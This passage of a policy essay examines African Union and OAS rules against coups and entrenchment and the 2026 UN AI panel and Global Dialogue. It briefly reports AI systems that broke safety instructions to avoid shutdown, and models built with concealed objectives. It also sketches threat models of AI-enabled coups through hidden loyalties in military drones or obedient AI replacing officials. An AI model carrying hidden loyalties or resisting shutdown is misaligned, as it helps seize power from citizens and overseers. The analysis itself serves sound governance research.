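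The attitude changed in the 1990s, as the Cold War ended and many African countries introduced elections. After a coup in Sierra Leone in 1997, the Organization of African Unity (OAU) condemned it and asked ECOWAS to help restore constitutional government. In 2000, heads of state meeting in Lomé, Togo, agreed on a general rule in the *Declaration on the Framework for an OAU Response to Unconstitutional Changes*. The African Union turned that rule into a treaty in 2007, the *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, which took effect in 2012 for the states that had ratified it. The OAS adopted its *Inter-American Democratic Charter* in 2001.

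| Rule | Seizures of power it forbids | Conduct by incumbents it forbids | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lomé Declaration, 2000 | Military coups; takeovers by mercenaries or rebels | Refusing to leave after losing a free and fair election | Suspension; after six months, sanctions such as visa bans and trade restrictions |
| Inter-American Democratic Charter, 2001 | An "unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order" | An "unconstitutional alteration" that seriously impairs the democratic order | For an interruption, suspension by a two-thirds vote; for an alteration, diplomacy and other decisions by the General Assembly |
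| African Charter, 2007 | Any coup; takeovers by mercenaries or rebels | Refusing to leave after losing; changing the constitution or laws in breach of the principles of democratic change | Suspension; a ban on perpetrators holding office; possible trials and economic sanctions |

Governments removed the Lomé Declaration's original provision against manipulating constitutions. According to the *Africa Governance Report 2023* by the African Peer Review Mechanism, an AU institution, the removal led people to see the declaration as an "insurance policy" for leaders who wanted to stay in office indefinitely. In the Organization of African Unity's *Decision on Unconstitutional Changes of Government in Africa*, the heads of state decided "to restrict the definition" to the four situations in the final text. Neither document gives the governments' reasons. The summit's host, President Gnassingbé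 Eyadéma of Togo, had taken power in a coup in 1967, and Togo abolished its presidential term limit two years after the summit.

The African Charter restored what the declaration had left out. Its list of illegal ways of "accessing or maintaining power" includes any change to the constitution or other laws that infringes the principles of democratic change of government. African heads of state have therefore addressed entrenchment in a binding treaty, although it does not define these principles.

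A later AU treaty, the Malabo Protocol of 2014, would make unconstitutional changes of government a crime that an African court could try. The crime would include major changes to electoral law made in the six months before an election without the consent of most political actors. But the African Peer Review Mechanism reported in 2023 that only 15 of the AU's 55 members had signed the protocol and that it was not in force. The protocol also gives serving heads of state immunity from prosecution, so the court could not try a president who had entrenched himself illegally while he remained in office.

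In the Americas, governments gave themselves less power to act against gradual entrenchment than against sudden coups. Under the Inter-American Democratic Charter, both an interruption and a serious alteration of democracy are obstacles to a government's participation in the OAS, but the article on how to suspend a country mentions only an interruption. The OAS can send a mission earlier to examine a threat to democracy, but only if the government concerned agrees. This condition suits a president who fears a coup and wants support, but it also lets a president who is himself the threat refuse the visit.

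The Charter's preamble refers to "due respect for the principle of nonintervention", so its drafters evidently thought the principle was compatible with suspending a government. *In Defense of Democracy*, by Lagos and Rudy, describes democracy in the Americas as having become an external, collective right as well as a domestic one. The United States and Canada belong to the OAS and endorsed the Seoul leaders' declaration on AI, so they could hardly have argued in Seoul that how governments take power is a purely domestic matter.

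### Seventeen coups out of twenty

The AU has punished most coups and almost no constitutional manipulation. Nyinevi and Fosu (2023), in *The African Union's Prohibition of Unconstitutional Changes of Government*, examined its record from 2001 to 2022 and found that it applied its sanctions consistently only to coups and other violent overthrows. Their later allAfrica article, *Africa's Power Grabs Are Rising*, reports that the AU enforced its prescribed sanctions in 17 of 20 coups. In six cases where incumbents manipulated a constitution to win or extend their time in office, the researchers found no evidence that the AU had responded directly to the manipulation. Its response was mixed in four other cases, in which incumbents tried to stay after losing an election.

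Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, even with so few cases. If the AU had been as likely to act on constitutional manipulation as on coups, with a probability of 0.85 each time, the probability that it acted in none of the six cases would have been 0.15^6, or about 1 in 88,000. This calculation assumes that the cases were independent. They were not, because leaders who had tolerated one third term would have found it awkward to punish the next, but that reluctance is part of the double standard.

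The figures also depend on what counts as manipulation. Odinkalu cites research by Siegle and Cook that found incumbents lifted or altered term limits 24 times in 18 African countries between 2002 and 2020. Nyinevi and Fosu's six cases are a much narrower selection. A broader count would make the AU look more tolerant, but it could also include changes that broke no rule.

The AU's own record is even more one-sided. The African Peer Review Mechanism's 2023 report lists 18 unconstitutional changes of government between 2003 and 2022, all involving soldiers or armed rebels. It lists no leader who stayed in power only by changing the constitution, although the African Charter had forbidden this since 2007.

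Some coups also went unpunished. When Chad's president died in April 2021, a military council led by his son took over and dissolved parliament, but the AU did not suspend the country. In Zimbabwe in 2017, soldiers confined President Robert Mugabe to his house until he resigned. The AU's chairman first said it looked like a coup, but the organisation later welcomed the resignation and did not suspend Zimbabwe. In both countries the new rulers could claim continuity with the old government, which made it easier for other leaders to accept them.

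The pattern in the Americas looks similar, though there are fewer cases. The OAS suspended Honduras within a week after its army removed the president in June 2009. It did not suspend Nicaragua for allowing President Daniel Ortega to run for another term despite a constitutional ban. Critics complained that neither the OAS secretary general nor its members were willing to call the collective assessment that its Charter allows in such a case.

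### A coup in Guinea and a third term in Burundi

The AU's treatment of Guinea shows that it is ready to act against a coup but that doing so can achieve little. In 2020 President Alpha Condé, who was close to the end of his second and last permitted term, introduced a new constitution and then won a third. The AU did not suspend Guinea for this. After Colonel Mamady Doumbouya overthrew Condé in September 2021, the AU's Peace and Security Council, the 15 member states that decide on suspensions, called for Condé's release and the soldiers' return to barracks, and quickly suspended the country. The EastAfrican's *African Union not doing enough to push for term limits* reports that when West African leaders met to discuss the coup, President George Weah of Liberia asked them whether such coups might be connected to the removal of term limits.

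The African Charter bars the perpetrators of a coup from standing in the elections meant to restore democracy. Doumbouya, who led the coup in Guinea, stood in the country's December 2025 election anyway and won. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown* reports that the Council congratulated him and lifted Guinea's suspension on 22 January 2026, five days after he was sworn in. The suspension had lasted more than four years without removing him from power. Guinea was not the only country where suspension failed to restore civilian rule. In March 2025 the Council was consulting six states in transition after coups, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Dealing with coup transitions competently and with consistency*.

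In Burundi, the president himself broke the rules. Pierre Nkurunziza had served two terms by 2015, the most the constitution allowed, but he ran again, arguing that the first did not count because parliament, not the voters, had elected him. The Constitutional Court ruled in his favour on 5 May. Eight days later, army officers tried to overthrow him while he was abroad. The AU condemned the attempted coup, which soon failed, and Nkurunziza won the election that July.

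The AU never suspended Burundi for Nkurunziza's third term, but in December 2015, after months of killings, its Peace and Security Council authorised a force of 5,000 to protect civilians there. Nkurunziza's government refused to admit the force, and the next month the AU's heads of state decided not to send troops without its consent. The norm of non-intervention clearly influenced the outcome, although the leaders may also have doubted that an invasion would save lives.

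A civil society group took the case to the East African Court of Justice, which belongs to a separate regional organisation, the East African Community. The court's lower chamber first held that it had no power to review a national court's decision. An appeal ruling required it to hear the case, and in December 2019 it dismissed the claim on its merits. The group appealed again. Nkurunziza died in June 2020, having served almost all of the disputed term, and in November 2021 the appeal judges held that the Constitutional Court's decision had violated the Community's treaty. A regional court could therefore rule on how a president had kept power, but the process took more than six years and ended too late to affect his rule.

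### Sovereignty, self-interest and the difficulty of judging

The self-interest of the heads of state who run the AU better explains why it treats coups and term extensions so differently than respect for sovereignty does. Any of them could be overthrown in a coup, and many might one day want another term. Respect for sovereignty alone cannot explain the difference, because suspending a country over a constitutional amendment is no more intrusive than suspending it over a change of president. Odinkalu quotes the lawyer Eki Omorogbe's description of the AU as "a club of incumbents" and argues that a norm also meant to protect fair elections and term limits has become a shield for rulers.

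A less cynical explanation is that coups are much easier to recognise. When soldiers announce on television that they have dissolved the government, there is little doubt about what has happened. A constitutional amendment usually follows a legal procedure, often including a referendum, and well-functioning democracies such as Germany have no limit on how long a head of government can serve. Outsiders must judge whether a particular change is an abuse, and Nyinevi and Fosu themselves call for a clear definition. They ask, for example, whether abolishing a term limit to benefit the sitting president violates the African Charter.

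Two of the cases in which the AU did oppose incumbents support this explanation. Laurent Gbagbo in Côte d'Ivoire in 2010 and Yahya Jammeh in The Gambia in 2016 each refused to leave office after losing an election. The AU backed an international effort to remove Gbagbo and declared that it would not recognise Jammeh, which is hard to explain if incumbents simply protect each other. Outsiders recognised each man's opponent as the winner, so the violation was obvious. The AU took no concrete action over Gabon's flawed election in 2016 or the long delay to elections in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where it was harder to say who should be governing.

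African governments criticise entrenchment in joint texts, even when they fail to punish it. In January 2022 the Peace and Security Council listed "manipulation of constitutions" and refusal to accept electoral defeat among the causes of unconstitutional changes of government. Two months later, an AU forum in Ghana recommended guidelines to prevent amendments that prolong a leader's time in office. Neither sovereignty nor self-interest kept the subject off the agenda in these cases. But the statements named no president and committed nobody to act against one. An AI declaration could be just as general, which makes it harder to argue that governments could never accept a sentence on entrenchment.

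### Whom an AI-enabled coup would threaten

How well sovereignty and self-interest explain the omission depends on who would carry out the coup. A general who took command of a country's military robots, or an AI executive who had built a hidden loyalty into them, would threaten the government in office, so presidents, kings and party leaders all have reason to want rules against that. The African and American rules show that governments will accept some outside interference in return for such protection. So neither sovereignty nor self-interest explains well why governments fail to mention this kind of AI-enabled coup. It could be better explained by the fact that the research is new, that no case has been documented, or that no forum is responsible for the subject. Some governments may also not want to admit publicly that their own forces might disobey them.

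The position changes if the head of state is the one seizing unchecked power. In 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress and suspended the courts with the army's support. The OAS condemned the move under an earlier procedure and pressed him to hold elections, which he did within the year, though he stayed in power until 2000. Fujimori needed officers willing to obey him. A president with loyal AI systems might not need such officers, and any leader who wanted that option would have reason to oppose a clause against it. Governments with no such plans might still worry that others would use the clause to accuse them.

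Sovereignty and self-interest are most convincing as explanations for the absence of entrenchment from intergovernmental risk agendas. Governments have the least to gain from a rule against entrenchment, and they could most easily defend entrenchment as lawful. The AU's record also suggests such a rule would be hard to enforce. But the African Charter shows governments sometimes sign one anyway, perhaps because they expect nobody to enforce it.

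If non-intervention were the main reason for the silence, organisations whose members had already accepted rules on democracy should address the concentration of political power in their AI texts. The Council of Europe did, by including the separation of powers in its AI treaty. The AU apparently did not do the same. Iluobe and Selvan, who studied African AI policy, found that concentrated power and democratic erosion were peripheral in the AU's continental AI strategy, even though AU members had agreed on far more explicit rules about coups than European governments had. Non-intervention may explain some of the silence in global forums, where democracies negotiate with monarchies and one-party states, but the AU's strategy needs another explanation.

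### Would the existing rules cover an AI-enabled coup?

Neither the AU nor the OAS is known to have applied its coup rules to AI. No occasion to do so has arisen, and the rules date from between 2000 and 2007.

The AU's heads of state originally asked the African Peer Review Mechanism to devote its 2023 report to governance and the "4th Industrial Revolution", a term that usually includes AI and robotics. After the series of coups that began in Mali in 2020, the AU changed the subject to unconstitutional changes of government, and none of the new report's five themes is about technology. This was a reasonable response to an urgent problem, but the AU could have kept both subjects and asked how one might affect the other.

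The wording of the rules would cover many AI-enabled coups without amendment. Suppose the head of an AI company used a hidden loyalty in an army's drones to depose an elected president. The Lomé Declaration mentions only a "military" coup, so the company's lawyer could argue that it does not apply because no soldiers took part. The African Charter forbids "any putsch or coup d'Etat" against a democratically elected government, whatever the means. It also introduces its list of violations with "inter alia" ("among other things"), which leaves room for methods the drafters did not foresee. In the Americas, the phrase "unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order" does not specify a method either.

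These rules would be harder to apply to a president who used AI against his own country's institutions. If he closed parliament by force, other governments in the Americas could call this an interruption of the democratic order. African governments would probably have to rely on the words "inter alia", since the African Charter's clause on coups protects elected governments and he would lead one. If he instead replaced the electoral commission's staff with obedient AI and then won the next election, he would not have refused to leave after losing, and he might not have changed any laws. His opponents would have to prove that the election was unfair using evidence from systems he controlled.

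Even where the rules apply, most of them take effect only after somebody has seized power. The African Charter does require governments to strengthen "constitutional civilian control over the armed and security forces". This helps guard against generals, but a president who personally commanded a robot army could claim to comply because he is a civilian. The Charter also lets the Peace and Security Council act when a situation might affect a country's democratic institutions, so the Council could in principle respond to the purchase of such an army before anyone used it. But the Charter does not require governments to tell the Council what they have bought or who controls it.

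Suspension might also be a weaker threat to a ruler with advanced AI. When suspension works, it is partly because officials, officers and business owners turn against their leader after they lose trade and travel. A leader who no longer needed these people could ignore their complaints. He would still depend on foreign suppliers if his country could not make its own chips or models, so sanctions on AI hardware could have more effect than exclusion from meetings. Neither the African nor the American rules mention such sanctions, though the African Charter's "punitive economic measures" are broad enough to include them.

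These rules also have limited reach in the countries where frontier AI is concentrated. China belongs to no regional organisation with a comparable rule against coups. The Inter-American Democratic Charter applies to the United States, and members of the Organization of American States could suspend the country by a two-thirds vote after a coup. But the United States pays the largest share of the organisation's budget, and a new ruler who already controlled the country's most advanced AI would probably lose little by leaving.

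## The UN scientific panel and the first Global Dialogue in 2026

The United Nations has no general rule against coups, but its members include both China and the United States, where nearly all frontier AI developers are based. The UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Five days before the meeting, its new scientific panel warned that concentrated AI capability "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". The two ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue later listed four areas of emerging convergence, which included unequal access to AI but not authoritarian capture.

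These events help test whether joint texts omit the concentration of political power because the evidence is thin. Governments had a warning from scientists they had appointed, and the scientists had published the references supporting it.

### What the panel measured

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The co-chairs are the journalist Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, whose International AI Safety Report had dropped its chapter on market concentration earlier in the year. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) returned to the subject in its preliminary report, which compared countries in two ways.

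| Measure, 2025 | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced | 59 (55%) | 35 (33%) | 13 (12%) |
| Computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

The United States has five times China's computing power on this measure but only 1.7 times as many notable models, probably because the model count weights small and large models equally. Both measures are inexact, since the computing figures omit secret clusters and a notable model may not be at the frontier.

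The panel's figures on markets are more extreme. One company has at least 80% of the world market at each of three steps in the supply chain: ASML in the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in making those chips, and Nvidia in designing AI chips. An 80% share alone adds 6,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. In high-speed memory, cloud services and access to AI models through programming interfaces, the three largest firms together have more than 60% of the market. Private companies built 91% of the notable models of 2025, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and who gets access.

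These numbers are good evidence of market concentration and of concentration among states, but they don't show whether anyone is using AI to escape political control.

### The evidence for "authoritarian capture"

The panel connects all three kinds of concentration by warning that political concentration could result when a few firms and countries hold most AI capability. No summit declaration makes that connection, and neither does the *Global Digital Compact*. But the panel doesn't say whether "capture" means that a ruler takes over the AI companies or that the companies' owners take over the state. The main text of its report never mentions coups, and it doesn't describe how a capture would happen.

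The sentence is in the executive summary, which has no references. The panel makes a similar claim in the chapter on human rights and democracy, saying that the concentration of computing and data in a few firms creates "a risk for authoritarianism". It cites two works for the concentration and two for the political risk. The second pair consists of a 2026 article on "technofascism" by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, a member of the panel, and *Technofeudalism*, a 2024 book by the economist Yanis Varoufakis. Expert bodies often cite their own members, but here a member's article is half of the support for the political risk. Both works are political arguments, and neither would help a diplomat judge how likely the danger is.

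Elsewhere, under the heading "Political power concentration", the panel writes mainly about data collection, privacy and regulatory capture. There it cites a UN report on privacy and a study of how computer-vision research feeds into surveillance technology. These sources support the claim that AI helps with surveillance, but linking surveillance to the dangers of concentrated AI requires a further argument. When the panel calls power concentration one of the "foundational threats to democratic society", it cites the EU's AI Act, a UN paper on the right to development and guidance from the Council of Europe. Those texts can show that officials are worried, but not that they are right to be.

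The panel has better evidence that governments can use AI to influence what people believe. It cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter control of the media, apparently because state-controlled news had entered the training data. This could help a government entrench itself, but it doesn't depend on concentrated AI capability, since a government can shape a foreign company's model this way without owning any AI.

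The panel does not cite *AI-Enabled Coups* for these claims. That paper would have supplied the step the panel left out, though mostly from forecasts. The panel had little time to look further. It first met in March and published on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment, which allows extensive review of drafts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

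### Limits on the panel

The General Assembly told the panel to be relevant to policy but not to prescribe it. Bengio defended this restriction at the launch, saying that recommendations would make the work very political and "pollute" the panel's ability to provide scientific evidence (Global Issues, *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*, 2026).

The panel suggested remedies for the AI divide but offered nothing comparable for market or political concentration. It wrote that better access to computing power, support for regional development and investment in more languages would make countries less dependent on foreign suppliers, and that a global fund proposed by the UN Secretary-General might help. McNeil criticises the panel for treating countries' exclusion from the AI economy as the problem and recommending no reform that would redistribute control.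 As he points out, a country can build its own data centres and still run them on Nvidia chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. The panel's mandate only partly excuses the omission, because it didn't stop the panel from discussing remedies for unequal access.

The exclusion of military matters is a firmer limit. The panel left out autonomous weapons and, where armed forces are concerned, chemical and biological misuse of AI. It also could not examine robot armies. This rule, which governments wrote, is partly why the panel's evidence on the concentration of political power is thin.

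Critics also question whether the panel is independent. Secretary-General António Guterres called it "fully independent" in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). A week later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues replied in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the report leaves open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund gave money or other support, and a UN office coordinates the secretariat.

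When governments negotiated the panel's mandate, they disagreed about how much influence they should have over it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some part in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The panel's independence from large technology companies was less controversial.

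The UN panel, which has members from China, Russia and Iran, used the phrase "authoritarian capture". A panel under close government control would probably have avoided the phrase, so its use suggests that governments did not dictate the text. But no member had to endorse every point, and governments can easily tolerate a warning that names no country. More independence would not have improved the references.

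### What governments put first

Before the Dialogue, the UN asked governments, organisations and individuals for their priorities and received 1,532 submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking fits the attention that joint texts give to the AI divide.

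The ranking can't show how much governments worry about concentrated power, because concentrated power wasn't one of the choices. The submission from the OECD (2026) reproduces the question. It asked respondents to select up to four of the themes that the General Assembly had set in 2025:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity-building
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
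- compatibility between different countries' rules
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

A government that feared an AI-enabled coup could have chosen safety, human rights or oversight, and nobody could have inferred that fear from its choice. Respondents could also raise other issues in writing, so their submissions would be better evidence of their concerns than the ranking.

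The question also asked about priorities for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity". A ministry in a country with no AI developer might consider loss of control the greatest danger and still choose capacity-building, because it can train its own officials but can't make a foreign model safer. Respondents chose several themes without ranking them, so the published ranking presumably reflects how many chose each one. If 80 out of 100 governments had chosen capacity-building and 78 safety, capacity-building would have come first despite nearly equal support. Tanner and colleagues don't report how many respondents chose each theme.

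The respondents were not a representative sample. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent the most. It describes the concentration of power among technology firms as a long-standing concern of these groups, so some submissions probably raised market concentration.

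In February 2026, ambassadors, UN officials, companies and campaigners met in New York to prepare for the year's negotiations. The United Nations Foundation's record of the meeting, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), uses "power concentration" for both control of computing power and geopolitical influence. Hadshar prefers the same phrase to "power grabs", but a diplomat who heard it from her might think of chips rather than political concentration.

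### Who raised concentration in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue, along with more than 1,000 companies, campaign groups and other organisations. The United Nations says it chose not to make the Dialogue a negotiation so that every country could take part on an equal footing, without the constraints of formal bargaining. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote the final summary as their own observations, so no government could block a sentence in it.

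The UN published transcripts made by speech-recognition software, with a warning that they are not official records. The transcript of the session on safety misspells its Costa Rican co-chair's name and renders HAIP, the acronym for a G7 reporting framework, as "Hype". A search of these transcripts for "coup" or "entrenchment" could easily miss mentions of those words.

Co-chair Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's minister of science and technology, repeated the panel's figures on models and computing power in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* and then said, "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence." She meant that the countries and companies with the most computing power have more say in which risks get measured, which tests count and who may certify a system as safe. She was criticizing concentration between states and in markets, which goes further than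 the usual complaint about access. She proposed a technical remedy, asking countries to agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and common incident reporting before the next Dialogue.

Other speakers in the session also discussed who sets the rules. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, said that poorer states might have to choose between accepting dominant frameworks that don't suit them and losing access to data, trade and investment. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and campaigners, said that a safety standard "set by a few" was neither accountable nor safe.

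The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports in *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* that Guterres named the concentration of AI power as one of the panel's main lessons, but it does not specify which kind he meant. Bengio said that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely deciding the speed and direction of AI, and called for a democratic approach. According to Tanner and colleagues, the American representative emphasised adoption, growth and "liberty-preserving deployment", while the EU's warned against a race to the bottom. Guterres also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons even though the Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI, so another speaker could have raised robot armies too.

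Campaigners did not press for a sentence on coups either. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), dated 31 July, sets out what five coalitions wanted in the co-chairs' summary. They asked for bans or moratoriums on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, both of which could help a government entrench itself, but they presented these as violations of human rights. They cited the panel on the erosion of shared reality and on legal liability, but not its sentence on authoritarian capture. None of their substantive recommendations mentions coups, an omission that governments' own interests can't explain.

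### From concentration to divides

UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas of convergence from the co-chairs' summary, which was published some time after the meeting. One is that AI holds great promise if people weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access. Another is that "persistent divides" in computing power, data, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. The other two are that human rights, especially the protection of children, matter throughout an AI system's life, and that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

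| Subject | The panel's report | Raised at the Dialogue | The four areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration between states | 90% of leading computing power in two countries | Who decides which risks get measured | "Persistent divides" |
| Market concentration | Single suppliers with at least 80% of a market | "Concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" | No company can govern AI alone |
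| Political concentration | "Authoritarian capture" | Nothing in ITU's account | Human rights in general |
| Loss of control | No reliable way to control highly autonomous AI | Common baselines for frontier systems | Risks in general |
| Harm to children | More than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos assessed in 2025 | A child safety pledge | Protection of children |

Describing the unequal distribution of computing power as "divides" rather than "concentration" draws attention to those who have little of it instead of those who have most. The obvious response to a divide is to supply more chips, training and money, which requires no change from the firms and governments that already lead.

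The fourth area comes closest to addressing concentrated power, but the co-chairs use it to argue for cooperation and for the UN as a place to meet. They don't warn that one company or government might come to dominate AI.

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes as AI divides, capacity, human rights, children and cooperation, with calls for more investment in computing power. It does not mention monopoly or authoritarian rule. The summary itself may mention them somewhere, but the co-chairs did not count them as a point of convergence.

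The co-chairs were looking for agreement, so a danger that one delegation raised and others ignored would not qualify as convergence, however serious it was. The effect is similar to that of strict consensus drafting, even though no state had a veto.

### Were states right to wait for better evidence?

The quality of the evidence can't be the main reason why the co-chairs included some subjects in the four areas and left out others. They included harm to children, which is well documented, but left out market concentration, even though the panel could give precise market shares for it. They also left out cybersecurity, although criminals have already used AI in cyberattacks and the panel described software flaws that a model had found after decades of human review. How many delegations raised a subject, and how few objected to it, probably mattered more.

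The panel did not require documented cases before warning of a risk. It warned that AI might help private individuals make biological weapons, though it admitted that the extent of this risk remains "poorly understood". Ministers at Seoul and in the G7 had named the same danger. For loss of control, the panel could cite laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. There is less evidence for a complete AI-enabled coup, but there is some, since researchers have built models with concealed objectives, which are one component of such a coup.

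Still, states have a reasonable case for leaving political concentration out. Nobody has documented an AI-enabled coup, and a diplomat who checked the panel's references would have found social theory and official statements of concern. A joint text that named every plausible danger would not help anyone set priorities. Governments also have limited time, and AI-generated abuse is already harming children. A warning about authoritarian capture gives a ministry nothing to act on if it includes no account of how capture would happen.

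Thin evidence is a good reason not to ban a technology or write a treaty, but a much weaker reason not to ask for more evidence. Governments could easily have asked for it. The panel can publish briefs on particular subjects and says that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". It plans briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, and may write others on subjects such as courts and financial markets, but it has announced none on concentrated power.

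Researchers could begin work on such a brief before any coup occurs. They could find out how many companies supply AI to a country's police and electoral commission, who can change the systems' instructions, and whether an outside auditor could detect a hidden loyalty. They could also compare countries where one official controls these systems with countries where several bodies share control. The panel's current figures do not allow this comparison because they cover the whole world in a single year.

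Bogantes Zamora's remark suggests a less innocent reason for the lack of evidence. According to the panel, companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. The executives who could build a hidden loyalty into a model therefore control much of the information that would reveal it. This doesn't prove that any of them has done so, but it makes the lack of evidence less reassuring than it would be for a danger outsiders could freely investigate.

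The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it too late. Waiting is especially risky with AI-enabled power concentration, because a government can still repair its systems and write new rules after a cyberattack, but a successful coup removes the people who would have written those rules from power.

Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The panel's first comprehensive report is due the same year (United Nations, 2026). The UN calls the Dialogue an annual event, but participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that its mandate covers only one more session. If the panel repeats its warning, explains the mechanism clearly and cites better sources, but the next summary again mentions only divides, thin evidence will be a much less plausible explanation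 for leaving the warning out.
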